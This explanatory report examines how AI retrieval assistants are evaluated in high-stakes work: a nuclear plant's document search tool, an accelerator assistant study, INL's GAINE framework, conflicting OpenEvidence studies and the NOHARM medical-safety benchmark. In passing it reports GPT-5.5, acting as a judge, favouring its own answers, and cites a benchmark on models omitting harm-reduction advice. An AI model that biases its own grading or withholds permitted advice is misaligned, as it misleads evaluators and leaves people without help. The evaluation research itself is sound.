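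Suppose a plant revises a maintenance procedure, and revision 14 changes how tightly workers should fasten the bolts on a valve. The text is otherwise almost identical to revision 13's, so an embedding model represents them in nearly the same way, and the old one may rank first. If both are in the top ten results, the search counts as a success even if the engineer opens the old one. Builders can filter out old revisions if the records are labelled properly. Federal quality rules also require plants to control which version of a procedure staff use, so the tool is not the only safeguard.

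Some questions can't be answered from a single document. Erin Bowe, who supervises innovation at the plant, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that staff want to type "find valve X" and get the valve's entire history. If that history is spread across eight records and the search has a 98% chance of finding each, independently of the others, the chance of finding all eight is about 85%.

Other documents may be missing from the index, perhaps because a scan was illegible. A hit rate is defined only for queries that have a correct result, so it doesn't measure how the search handles queries that have none. The search will usually return ten results anyway, and the engineer must work out that none of them is right.

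Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told The Markup that document search isn't risky because a worker can go back to the old way of searching if the AI fails. That is a good answer when the failure is obvious. If an average search takes 15 minutes, the plant's 15,000 hours would amount to 60,000 searches a year, and a 98% hit rate would leave the right document out of the top ten in 1,200 of them. It is unknown how many of those misses the engineers would notice.

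The summaries add another source of error. The Markup notes that a summary could be wrong but would not alter the document, which protects an engineer who goes on to read the document. But some of the time saved presumably comes from reading less, and there seem to be no published data on how often Diablo Canyon staff open the original before acting.

### Testing a similar assistant with 50 questions

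A research laboratory has published a much more detailed test of a similar tool. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for staff at the Advanced Photon Source, a particle accelerator in Illinois that produces X-rays for research. The assistant answers questions using logbooks, technical documents, maintenance requests and staff chat.

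They built the test in four steps:

1. An LLM wrote 50 questions, 49 of them answerable, from sampled records, along with reference answers.
2. Each reference answer was split into between three and ten separate facts, at least two of them marked as vital.
3. Five versions of the system answered the questions. The simplest used a keyword search and one pass through an LLM. The most elaborate also searched by meaning and through a graph of linked faults and repairs, and could search again if its draft scored poorly.
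4. An LLM from a different company judged which facts each answer contained and whether the retrieved passages supported its claims.

One run of this evaluation took about 5,000 model calls. The most elaborate version of the assistant gave 70.3% of the vital facts and the simplest gave 63.8%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.1 to +15.6 percentage points. None of the ten comparisons between versions was statistically significant. By a rough calculation from that interval, the evaluation would need about 200 questions and 20,000 calls to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

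The search usually put the right record at or near the top of the list, partly because the researchers kept only questions whose source it could find. Even so, the best version left out about 30% of the vital facts, and 8.7% of its claims lacked support. Sainju and colleagues found that errors on the hard questions were typically omissions. When asked to summarise two months of studies on one topic, the system got the outline and the dates right but gave only a quarter of the vital facts. Neutron Enterprise uses different models and documents, so these figures don't apply to it, but they show that a system can usually find the right record and still give seriously incomplete answers.

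In the same study, an embedding model trained on accelerator physics did no better than general-purpose models on a sample of the accelerator's documents. Atomic Canyon, however, credits its nuclear training for NIVA's ability to find the right record. That may well be correct for nuclear documents, but establishing it would require testing nuclear-trained and general-purpose models on the same queries.

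The accelerator team still has most of the work of a careful test ahead of it. A second automated judge, from a third company, largely agreed with the first, but the team has yet to check either against human experts, and two LLMs can misread the same terse logbook entry. Staff asked only about eight real questions a day, so collecting the 3,000 needed to test a limit of one failure in 1,000 would take a year. The system also kept changing. After freezing the set of documents for the test, the team added two more collections to the live version, including about 103,000 records of beam downtime.

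### The INL benchmark

The agreement between Atomic Canyon and INL was supposed to give the nuclear industry a common test. Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025) reports a six-month timetable for assembling the data, defining the tasks and metrics, and writing a technical summary. Atomic Canyon promised to release everything under open licences. Lauderdale told Latitude Media that the company had brought in INL as a "neutral third party", which was sensible because the company was helping to write the test for its own product.

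Six months after the announcement was March 2026. By early December 2026, neither partner appeared to have published the suite or any results. By then, NIVA had been available to the whole fleet for more than three months.

Other nuclear benchmarks came out in the meantime. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) tests LLMs' knowledge of nuclear science, and *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) uses the exam that reactor operators take. But a model could pass an exam and still retrieve an outdated procedure. The INL suite may not reveal that error either, since its stated purpose is to test systems that search public nuclear documents. Each plant would still have to test the tool on its own records.

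### How GAINE works

INL researchers did publish a guide to choosing tests, in July 2026. Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, adapted it from an earlier framework for evaluating control rooms. A developer would use it roughly like this:

1. Map the work the LLM is meant to help with. No amount of evaluation makes up for a poorly understood workflow.
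2. Identify the phase of the project: preparing the data, developing the model, deploying the system or monitoring it in use.
3. Choose the type of evaluation: verification, validation (here, whether the system works as intended) or benchmarking against other systems or earlier versions.
4. Decide whether a program can do the evaluation, whether it needs people, or both.
5. Match the effort to the risk. A safety-critical system may need every evaluation, while a minor update to a proven one may need only a few.

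Four phases, three types and two ways of carrying them out make 24 boxes. The table gives illustrative questions for a plant's document assistant.

| | Data | Development | Deployment | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Are the scans legible and the revision numbers right? | Did training follow the specification? | Does the assistant stay within its permitted uses? | Does it still do so after an update? |
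| Validation | Do the documents cover what staff ask about? | Does the search find the right document? | Can engineers complete real tasks with it? | Can they still do so a year later? |
| Benchmarking | Is the coverage as good as in the old index? | Is the model better than its rivals? | Is the new release better than the last one? | Has accuracy drifted? |

Atomic Canyon's 98% fits best in a single box, the automated validation of a model during development.

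Boring and colleagues give two examples. In the first, INL is digitising the records of 52 historic research reactors, many of which predate any standard way of classifying such documents. Experts must sort the records before automated checks can begin. The second example is a small language model that finds and summarises NRC documents. Researchers compared several versions using both automated scores and people's judgements, and found that a system could do well on the standard metrics but still have shortcomings when people used it.

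GAINE calls for human evaluation when no objective measure can show whether an answer is correct and complete, or when an error could have serious consequences in operation. These conditions cover much of what a document assistant might do beyond search. Boring and colleagues leave specific metrics to future guidance. For now, an assessor who follows the framework will know to test the assistant with engineers doing real tasks, but not how many engineers or tasks to include, or how many failures to accept.

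### How the plant and the regulator treat the tool

US rules classify nuclear equipment by its function. Equipment is safety-related if it has to work during and after an accident to keep the reactor's cooling system intact, shut the reactor down or limit a release of radiation. Such equipment must meet strict quality requirements and, where relevant, be tested to show that it can survive heat, radiation or an earthquake. Neutron Enterprise searches documents, which is none of these functions. If it crashes, the pumps keep running and engineers can search for documents as they did before they had it.

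PG&E describes the tool similarly. Zawalick called it a "copilot" and said it was not a "decision-maker". The NRC does not appear to have published its own classification. Lauderdale told The Markup that Atomic Canyon had no official relationship with the regulator but briefed it voluntarily.

The classification makes sense for equipment that does harm by failing to work. A search tool is more likely to do harm while working normally, by giving an engineer an incomplete answer that leads to a bad repair. The rules address that risk indirectly, through requirements on the engineer's work and on whoever reviews it. The rules can also restrict who does a task. Nuclear Engineering International, describing gaps in the NRC's regulatory guides, cites LLM advisers in radiation safety, where the guides imply that only certified professionals may do certain tasks. It also reports that the guides on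 safety-related software are adequate for AI but may need supplementing.

### Whether the line will hold

The case for leaving the tool outside the stricter rules is that the industry has so far kept AI away from the controls. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in October 2026 that these assistants "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Lauderdale has said that he does not want AI running a nuclear plant "right now", and he expects the industry's caution to guard against that. The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a state-appointed group, learned of the project from the press. After fact-finding visits in December 2024 and January 2025, it called the plant's use of AI positive and had no safety concerns. At the time, users were searching public documents.

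Tamara Kneese of the non-profit Data & Society accepts that AI can make document retrieval more efficient, but she told The Markup that she doubted the plant would use it only for that. Dawn Addis, who represents the area in the state assembly, wanted guardrails for a similar reason.

Kneese's prediction looks right about advice, though not about control. By 2025, Diablo Canyon's project director was talking about applying the tool to writing procedures, training and assessments. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, lists a troubleshooting module that would produce "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". At the August launch, Atomic Canyon was aiming to pilot it before the end of the year. The module would leave the decision to an engineer and would not operate the controls, so it could stay outside the equipment rules. But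 a hit rate would be a poor measure of its safety, because a plan can cite the right documents and omit a necessary step. Going back to the old way of searching won't help an engineer who does not know that the step is missing.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) goes further, describing a prototype set of AI agents that guide operators through procedures in a simulated control room while estimating their workload and chance of error. If the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the system requires human approval. The operator stays in charge, but the system's advice would reach people who are operating the reactor.

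Lauderdale agrees that applications introducing risk will need guardrails and regulation. But for advisory tools that don't count as safety-related equipment, companies and plants largely decide when a tool introduces such risk. In a 2024 report for the NRC, the Southwest Research Institute looked for outside standards that could help fill the gaps in the agency's rules on AI and found no practical ones.

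## OpenEvidence and the studies that disagree about it

OpenEvidence is a RAG tool for doctors, much like the one engineers use at Diablo Canyon, but it draws on medical literature, and many of the questions are about how to treat a patient. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) reports that the company licenses articles from leading journals, offers the tool free to licensed US clinicians and earns its money from drug and device advertising. According to Martyniuk and McNeil's *OpenEvidence* (2026), the company's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, has described the tool as a search engine and not an "answer engine".

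Clinicians took up OpenEvidence very quickly. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study in JAMA that counted 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, according to a French-language article titled *OpenEvidence* (2026). Figures for the share of US physicians who use the tool come from the company. It claimed 40% in 2025 and 65% in April 2026, the second figure reported in Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*.

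The company was already making the 40% claim by December 2025, when Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues compared the tool with general-purpose LLMs in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. They described earlier evaluations as either the company's own or qualitative.

In the JAMA study, a third of the questions were about treatment and 14% were about diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions were outside the doctor's own field, where a doctor is less likely to catch a wrong answer.

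### The Nature Medicine study

The December 2025 comparison, from NYU Langone Health in New York, used 500 questions from MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Another 500 came from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, which grades answers against physicians' checklists. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the grading, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest on both sets.

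Nature Medicine published a revised version in June 2026, along with a *Peer Review File* containing the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies. One reviewer objected that the same company had made the benchmark, the judge and one of the top systems. The reviewer also pointed out that both benchmarks are public, so the questions might have been in the general models' training data. Nobody had checked the grading against physicians' judgement.

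In response, the researchers added 100 questions that clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT at work. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer.

The general models stayed ahead of the medical tools. On the real questions, Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52. OpenEvidence averaged 3.24, Google's free search summaries 3.27, and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant from the publisher of a widely used medical reference, 3.17. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that OpenEvidence got 89.6% on the exam questions, against 97.4% for Gemini, and 62.6% on HealthBench, against 88.0% for GPT.

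The researchers agreed with the reviewer that the physicians' ratings should be the primary evidence. The HealthBench scores are hard to interpret. OpenEvidence's HealthBench answers, from September 2025, scored 74.3% in the first version of the study, when GPT-4.1 was the only judge. The same answers scored 62.6% after a panel of three LLMs replaced it, although other details of the scoring may also have changed. The researchers had also replaced the general models with newer versions, which they queried in February 2026.

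### Real-POCQi

Later that June, OpenEvidence came first in a different comparison. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in a single week. They call the collection Real-POCQi. A total of 149 physicians each saw pairs of answers to questions from their own specialty and chose the better one on five criteria, or called it a tie. The main measure was the win difference:

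$$\text{win difference} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

Physicians judged OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's 45% of the time and less accurate 15% of the time, a win difference of 30 points. Its average win difference against three general models was 25 points for accuracy, 26 for ease of verification, 30 for clinical usefulness, 31 for completeness and 39 for the quality of its sources.

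Most of these wins were modest. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers rated "much better", the difference for accuracy fell to 10 points. The result for source quality is odd because physicians in the main analysis could not see the citations and had to rely on sources mentioned in the text. Physicians took a median of about two minutes per comparison, so most were probably judging accuracy from memory.

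Longer answers tended to win. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which may explain much of why it came last. But OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 17 points even when its answer was the shorter one. Familiarity does not explain its lead either, since physicians without an OpenEvidence account still favoured it by 23 points on accuracy, compared with 34 points among those with an account.

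### Why the results differ

| | Nature Medicine study | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100 put to the hospital's private GPT | 620 put to OpenEvidence |
| Other questions | 500 from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench | 187 from HealthBench |
| Judges of the real questions | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Scoring of the real questions | Each answer separately, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
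| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenEvidence version | September 2025 for the benchmarks, February 2026 for the real questions | June 2026 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Web browser | API, a direct connection for software |
| Who ran it | NYU researchers with public and foundation grants | Academics analysed it; OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians |

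In each study, the best performers were the kind of tool that doctors had originally asked the real questions. Doctors may well ask OpenEvidence different questions than they ask a general chatbot. But this difference cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because OpenEvidence also came first on the HealthBench questions in Feng and colleagues' study, by 14 points on accuracy, after trailing badly on questions from the same benchmark in the Nature Medicine study.

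OpenEvidence may have improved between September 2025 and June 2026, but it has no public version numbers, so an outsider cannot tell how much it changed.

Formatting probably mattered too. OpenEvidence's lowest score in the NYU study was 2.84, for clarity. A reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers, but the researchers declined because doctors see each product with its own formatting. Feng and colleagues displayed every answer in the same format, so their physicians were rating mainly the text rather than the product as doctors see it. Both choices are defensible. Clarity accounts for only part of the gap. If the overall score is a simple average, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three criteria, still below the general models' overall scores.

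The judges on HealthBench also differed. The NYU researchers used LLMs, and Feng and colleagues used physicians. When Feng and colleagues had three LLMs repeat the physicians' comparisons, the LLMs mostly agreed that OpenEvidence was best but ranked the other systems quite differently. GPT-5.5 clearly favored its own answers.

Physicians did not agree closely with one another either. The NYU raters' agreement on individual answers was between 0.10 and 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though their ratings were rarely more than one point apart. Agreement among Feng and colleagues' raters was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 on ease of verification. Averaging hundreds of ratings can still produce a reliable ranking, but it does not show whether a particular answer was right.

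People have questioned the independence of both studies. OpenEvidence demanded that Nature Medicine retract the NYU paper, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the company claims it had refused the researchers' request for API access for a competing product. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, said the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results. The paper's December 2025 version lists consulting work for Google, which makes Gemini.

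Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, and Feng analysed the data without knowing which system was which. But OpenEvidence emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians, and the 1.2% who completed it may not be typical.

Feng and colleagues published their questions, answers and ratings, but the NYU researchers released only a sample of their 100 questions. The obvious next test is for independent physicians to score the public Real-POCQi answers one at a time, using the NYU scale. If OpenEvidence still came first, the scoring method probably would not explain the disagreement.

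### What the rankings leave out

Neither study followed patients or recorded what the doctors who asked the questions did with the answers. Pairwise comparisons also do not give an error rate, because the better of two answers can still be dangerous.

The NYU physicians flagged harmful content and found no significant difference between systems. But by the $3/n$ rule, a system that gave no harmful answers to 100 questions could still have a true rate of harmful answers of up to about 3%. OpenEvidence receives more than a million questions a day, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean more than 1,000 harmful answers a day.

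The physicians may have failed to flag some harmful omissions, because missing information is easy to overlook when the task is to flag harmful content. When the NYU researchers sorted the physicians' written comments on low-scoring answers, they counted 12 omissions of safety-critical information by OpenEvidence, four each by GPT and Claude, and two by Gemini. This is weak evidence, because comments were optional and the researchers chose the categories afterwards. The NOHARM benchmark is meant to score harm from omissions directly.

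Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that nobody expects reference material to necessarily affect patient outcomes. This is reasonable when a doctor looks up a drug dose, but less convincing when a doctor asks what to do for a patient in an unfamiliar field. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT thinks there is not enough evidence that any of these systems improves outcomes.

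### Where medical RAG fails

A rating of the finished answer also does not locate the fault when the answer is bad. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, looked for it by checking each stage of a medical RAG system. They put 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US licensing exam, to two LLMs, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Each answered with and without RAG. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 annotations covering three stages:

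1. **Retrieval.** The experts compared the 16 passages found for each question with the facts a correct answer had to contain. They judged 78% of the passages irrelevant.
2. **Evidence selection.** Of the retrieved passages that the models cited, 59% were irrelevant for GPT-4o and 57% for Llama. GPT-4o failed to cite 51% of the relevant passages, and Llama about 72%.
3. **Answer writing.** Compared with the same models without RAG, factual accuracy fell by up to 6% and completeness by up to 5%.

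The final answers got only slightly worse because an LLM can often answer from what it learned in training, even if the search finds nothing useful. An overall score therefore reflects both the model's training and the quality of the search. Suppose two assistants each get 80% of questions right. One makes errors because its search misses the relevant guideline, while the other finds the guideline but doesn't use it. Their scores don't show that the first needs a better search and the second needs a better model or prompt.

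The score also does not measure whether the citations support the answer. GPT-4o's answer gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used that dose but did not examine its safety. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

Kim and colleagues then tried filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the search query. On 45 difficult published cases, Llama's accuracy was 71% with these changes and 60% without retrieval, though a difference of five cases could be chance. In the cases where experts checked the evidence, 36% of the passages Llama cited were still irrelevant.

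GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024 and are far behind current models, so these failure rates should not be applied to today's tools. But standard RAG still caused problems for newer models in a later revision of the study. It lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points across five sets of medical questions and by 5.0 points on difficult published cases. The improved version of RAG recovered most of the loss. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models can already answer most of what such tests cover, so retrieved passages add little and can mislead. Retrieval may be much more useful for questions about a new guideline or a hospital's own protocol, which these tests rarely include.

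OpenEvidence may perform very differently, because it has its own search system and licensed journals. Kim and colleagues recommend checking such tools stage by stage. An outsider can check the articles OpenEvidence cites, but not the passages its search found and its LLM didn't use.

### Real references and cautious triage

In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked whether OpenEvidence's references exist. They gave it 150 prompts and examined all 4,979 references it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Earlier LLMs often invented references, and this is good evidence that OpenEvidence does not share that fault.

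Lotan and colleagues did not assess whether the references supported the answers. The ibuprofen answer would have passed their test because the study it cited was real. The answers in the audit averaged 33 references each. At one minute per reference, a doctor would need about half an hour to check one answer. This matters for the FDA's condition that professionals be able to review the basis of a recommendation.

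*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) looks at the direction of the tool's errors, which is closer to measuring harm. OpenEvidence had to decide how urgently the patient needed care in each of 960 prompts, a benchmark used earlier to test ChatGPT Health, a consumer product. The prompts come from 30 scenarios, each with and without objective clinical data, and vary details such as the patient's background.

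On the clear cases where it gave a recommendation, OpenEvidence was right 71.3% of the time. It underestimated the urgency of 12.5% of emergencies, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health in the earlier test. It missed 25% of emergencies when the prompt lacked objective data and none when the data was included. It recommended too much care for 68% of patients who could have stayed at home.

These results favour OpenEvidence, but the 960 prompts were based on only 30 scenarios, so they provide much less evidence than 960 independent cases would. Overestimating urgency is safer for the individual patient than underestimating it, but it can fill emergency departments with people who do not need them.

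### Scores that cannot be converted

The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* had found eleven peer-reviewed evaluations of OpenEvidence by January 2026. The tool did best on structured questions covered by guidelines and was less consistent on complex cases. It often reinforced the doctor's decision instead of changing it, which may mean that the doctor was already right or that the tool failed to correct a mistake.

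Each study tends to use its own scale. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries rated 88% of OpenEvidence's answers completely or almost entirely accurate, and also scored the answers for "creativity and originality". An unpublished study cited by Boing Boing found that the tool answered fewer than 45% of harder medical questions correctly.

| Test | Measure | OpenEvidence's result |
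|---|---|---|
| Nature Medicine, exam questions | Correct answers | 89.6% |
| Nature Medicine, real questions | Average rating from 1 to 4 | 3.24 |
| Real-POCQi | Win difference for accuracy | 25 points |
| Jia and colleagues | Correct triage in clear cases | 71.3% |
| *Promise or Precaution* | Answers rated completely or almost entirely accurate | 88% |
| Unpublished study | Correct answers to harder questions | Under 45% |

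None of these results can be converted into another, or into a safety requirement such as at most one harmful answer in 1,000. A hospital can cite Real-POCQi to support buying OpenEvidence, or the Nature Medicine study to support choosing a general model, but either way it wouldn't know how often its choice gives dangerous advice or whether its doctors would notice.

A shared test would at least let hospitals compare products and releases, provided it used the same questions and scoring each time and was rerun after each major update. Feng and colleagues see the cost of collecting expert ratings again as a barrier, yet OpenEvidence was able to gather its ratings in six days because the physicians only had to state preferences. Agreeing on correct answers and on which errors are dangerous would take longer, and following patients would take even longer.

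OpenEvidence has changed since these studies. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that in September 2026 the company announced three new models and its Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA. On 4 December, Pennic (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* that the company was offering to connect the tool to any US health system's patient records without licence or integration fees. Neither the NYU researchers nor Feng and colleagues tested the new models or the tool connected to patient records.

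## NOHARM: making a safety benchmark for medical advice

A physician rating a finished answer can easily overlook what is missing from it, which is one reason the studies of OpenEvidence give no reliable rate of dangerous advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists decide in advance what a good answer to each question should and should not contain. They published their benchmark, NOHARM, in *First, do NOHARM* in December 2025 and a heavily revised version in July 2026.

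Making NOHARM's answer key was slow, but testing a new system on the benchmark is quick. ARISE, the Stanford–Harvard research network behind NOHARM, runs the *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, where a developer supplies a connection to the system and software tests it automatically.

### Finding 100 usable cases

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist advises from the medical record. Real questions like these have the gaps and irrelevant details that exam writers usually remove. Wu and colleagues narrowed them down in stages:

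1. They started with 16,399 consultations and kept the 4,356 that were recent and had a specialist's reply.
2. Three physicians read a random sample from ten specialties and chose 149 cases with enough detail and clinical importance.
3. The physicians altered details such as exact ages and laboratory values so that nobody could identify the patients.
4. Specialists reviewed each case and its recommended care. They corrected or added something in 61% of cases, and a single rejection excluded a case.
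5. Ten cases from each specialty went into the benchmark.

The specialists also picked ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. These 1,000 variants bring the benchmark to 1,100 tasks. Every model scored lower on the variants, so the changes did affect the advice.

### Rating 4,249 possible actions

To score omissions, the researchers needed a list of what each answer could have included. They asked eight LLMs for good and bad recommendations on every case and got 17,278. A physician used two LLMs to help merge the duplicates, which left 4,249 actions, about 42 per case. These actions include tests, drugs, referrals and advice to the patient.

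Three physicians from a panel of 29 then rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. The panel included 23 specialists or subspecialists and produced 12,747 ratings. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means the doctor should not take it, so recommending it is an error of commission. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain.

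An error is more severe the further the action's rating is from the middle of the scale. It is severe if the rating is 1 or 9, moderate if 2 or 8, and mild if 3 or 7. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so, and otherwise moved it down a level. For 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, the three ratings were within two points of one another. That figure excludes the uncertain actions and reflects practice at academic medical centres, which may differ from practice at a rural clinic.

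If each rating took a minute, the ratings alone took about 212 hours of physicians' time.

### Matching an answer to the list

The systems reply in ordinary prose, so Wu and colleagues use an automated judge to work out which of the listed actions each reply recommends. One LLM extracts the recommendations and matches them to the list, marking each action as fully, partly or not addressed, and a second LLM corrects the matches. To check the judge, three physicians labelled 1,410 matches by hand. The judge's agreement with the physicians averaged 0.80, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 among the physicians themselves.

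That is unusually good for an automated judge. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites research in which LLMs that gave answers absolute scores had an agreement of about 0.04. NOHARM's judge probably does better because its task is much narrower. It only has to check whether an answer recommends a biopsy, because physicians have already decided how much a missing biopsy matters.

This approach has two weaknesses, both of which would tend to raise the share of errors that are omissions. An action that the answer implies but does not state may count as an omission. The scores also cover only actions on the list, so a dangerous recommendation that neither the eight LLMs nor the physicians proposed may not count against a system.

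### Scoring a simplified case

Suppose a doctor asks about a patient whose mole has grown and darkened. In the invented list below, the three physicians agree on every rating. The weights are NOHARM's own: 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe.

| Action | Rating | Type of error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a biopsy of the mole | 9 | Severe, if omitted | 24 |
| Examine the rest of the skin | 8 | Moderate, if omitted | 8 |
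| Advise on sun protection | 7 | Mild, if omitted | 1 |
| Order a whole-body scan | 3 | Mild, if recommended | 1 |
| Prescribe a steroid cream | 2 | Moderate, if recommended | 8 |

The score combines two fractions. Precision, $P$, falls when an answer recommends something harmful, and recall, $R$, falls when it leaves out something useful:

$$P = \frac{\text{weight of appropriate actions recommended}}{\text{weight of all listed actions recommended}}$$

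$$R = \frac{\text{weight of appropriate actions recommended}}{\text{weight of all appropriate actions on the list}}$$

The case score is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both fractions are.

Answer A recommends the biopsy, sun protection and the scan. Its precision is 25/26 (96%). Its recall is 25/33 (76%) because it leaves out the skin examination. Its score is 85%.

Answer B recommends the skin examination and sun protection. Everything in it is correct, so its precision is 100%. But it leaves out the biopsy, so its recall is 9/33, or 27%, and its score is 43%. NOHARM also reduces the score for a case to zero if there is any severe error. A physician checking Answer B line by line would find nothing to correct, yet a patient whose doctor followed it might have an undiagnosed melanoma.

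One physician's rating can also make a large difference. In the example, if one of the three had given the biopsy an 8 instead of a 9, omitting it would be a moderate error, and Answer B would score 69%. Wu and colleagues tried many sets of weights and picked one that kept the ranking of the models stable. They also found that the zero rule and a penalty for long answers hardly changed the ranking. But these choices affect the scores, so an assessor can rely on the scores more for comparing systems than for deciding whether any one system is safe enough.

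### Results from the two versions

The main figure is the share of cases in which a system's answer contains at least one severe error. Wu and colleagues call this potential for severe harm because it assumes the doctor follows the answer exactly and does nothing else.

| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the main results | 31 models | 20 models and 4 clinical RAG tools |
| Highest rate of potential severe harm | 22.2% of cases | 24.6% of cases |
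| Severe errors that were omissions | 76.6% | More than 80% |

By July, Wu and colleagues had revised the benchmark and changed the set of systems, so the higher maximum that month does not mean that models had become worse. The set still included some older models for comparison.

In July, the four clinical tools had the lowest rates, down to 2.9%. As a group they did better than the leading general models, the opposite of the Nature Medicine result. The ranking depended somewhat on the prompt. Asking for a more complete answer raised the general models' scores and lowered the clinical tools' scores, but the tools stayed ahead.

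Companies soon used the results in their marketing. Mullie (2026) announced Doximity's success on 15 July in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*. Thirteen days later, in *Independent benchmark* (2026), AMBOSS put its own tool first, ahead of Doximity's, with the 2.9% rate. But Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe errors among the four clinical tools.

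The benchmark is too small to separate them. A model that misses the biopsy in one version of a case will probably miss it in the other ten. Given the correlations Wu and colleagues report, 1,100 tasks carry about as much information as 115 to 185 unrelated ones. By a rough calculation, a measured rate of 2.9% is then compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 7%. Testing a limit of 1 in 1,000 would require 3,000 unrelated cases. Rating them would take roughly 6,400 hours, at about 127 ratings per case and a minute per rating.

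Tests that take less work to build are not a good substitute. In the December version, safety scores correlated only moderately (0.61 to 0.64) with scores on two general benchmarks. In July, Wu and colleagues compared NOHARM with six other benchmarks. Across all the models, more capable ones made fewer severe errors, but among the top half, which hospitals mostly choose from, general capability barely predicted the rate of severe errors.

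The systems Wu and colleagues tested also differed from those that doctors use, because the main results came through an API. When the researchers typed about a tenth of the tasks into the products by hand, the scores were lower than through the API wherever they had both results. The two tests were up to two months apart, which may account for some of the gap.

### Compared with recommending nothing

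NOHARM's baseline makes the 24.6% rate easier to interpret. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that never recommends any action. It makes no errors of commission, but it omits every action a patient needs, and it had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model tested had a lower rate.

The baseline also limits severe omissions to 37 of the 100 cases. In the other 63, the list has no action so important that leaving it out counts as a severe error. If four-fifths of the worst model's severe errors were omissions, it left out a critical action in about 20 of the 37 cases, or more than half. The best system did so in about three at most. The difference between the two systems is the same as before, but the worst model looks much less reliable when one counts only these 37 cases.

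Doing better than nothing is a low standard, though, because a patient's doctor would rarely do nothing. In these cases, the doctor had already written to a specialist. Wu and colleagues are right that harm from AI advice has to be weighed against the harm patients suffer without it, especially where specialists are scarce. The relevant baseline is what the doctor would have done unaided. Wu and colleagues also caution that the rates do not estimate how often patients come to harm, since physicians chose the cases partly for their clinical importance.

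Models can omit medical advice for reasons other than ignorance, and can do so more on some topics than on others. *IatroBench* (2026), another benchmark for medical omissions, scores the harm from them on a scale of 0 to 4 in 60 scenarios. In one scenario on harm reduction, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five runs, while four of the other five models averaged 0.2 or less. GPT-5.2 averaged 0 in a scenario from another group, a difference that a single average for the model would hide.

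### Adding a second and third model

If omissions are the main problem, one remedy is to have another model look for them. Wu and colleagues tried having a model revise its own answer, having a second and third model revise it in turn, and having one model combine several independent answers.

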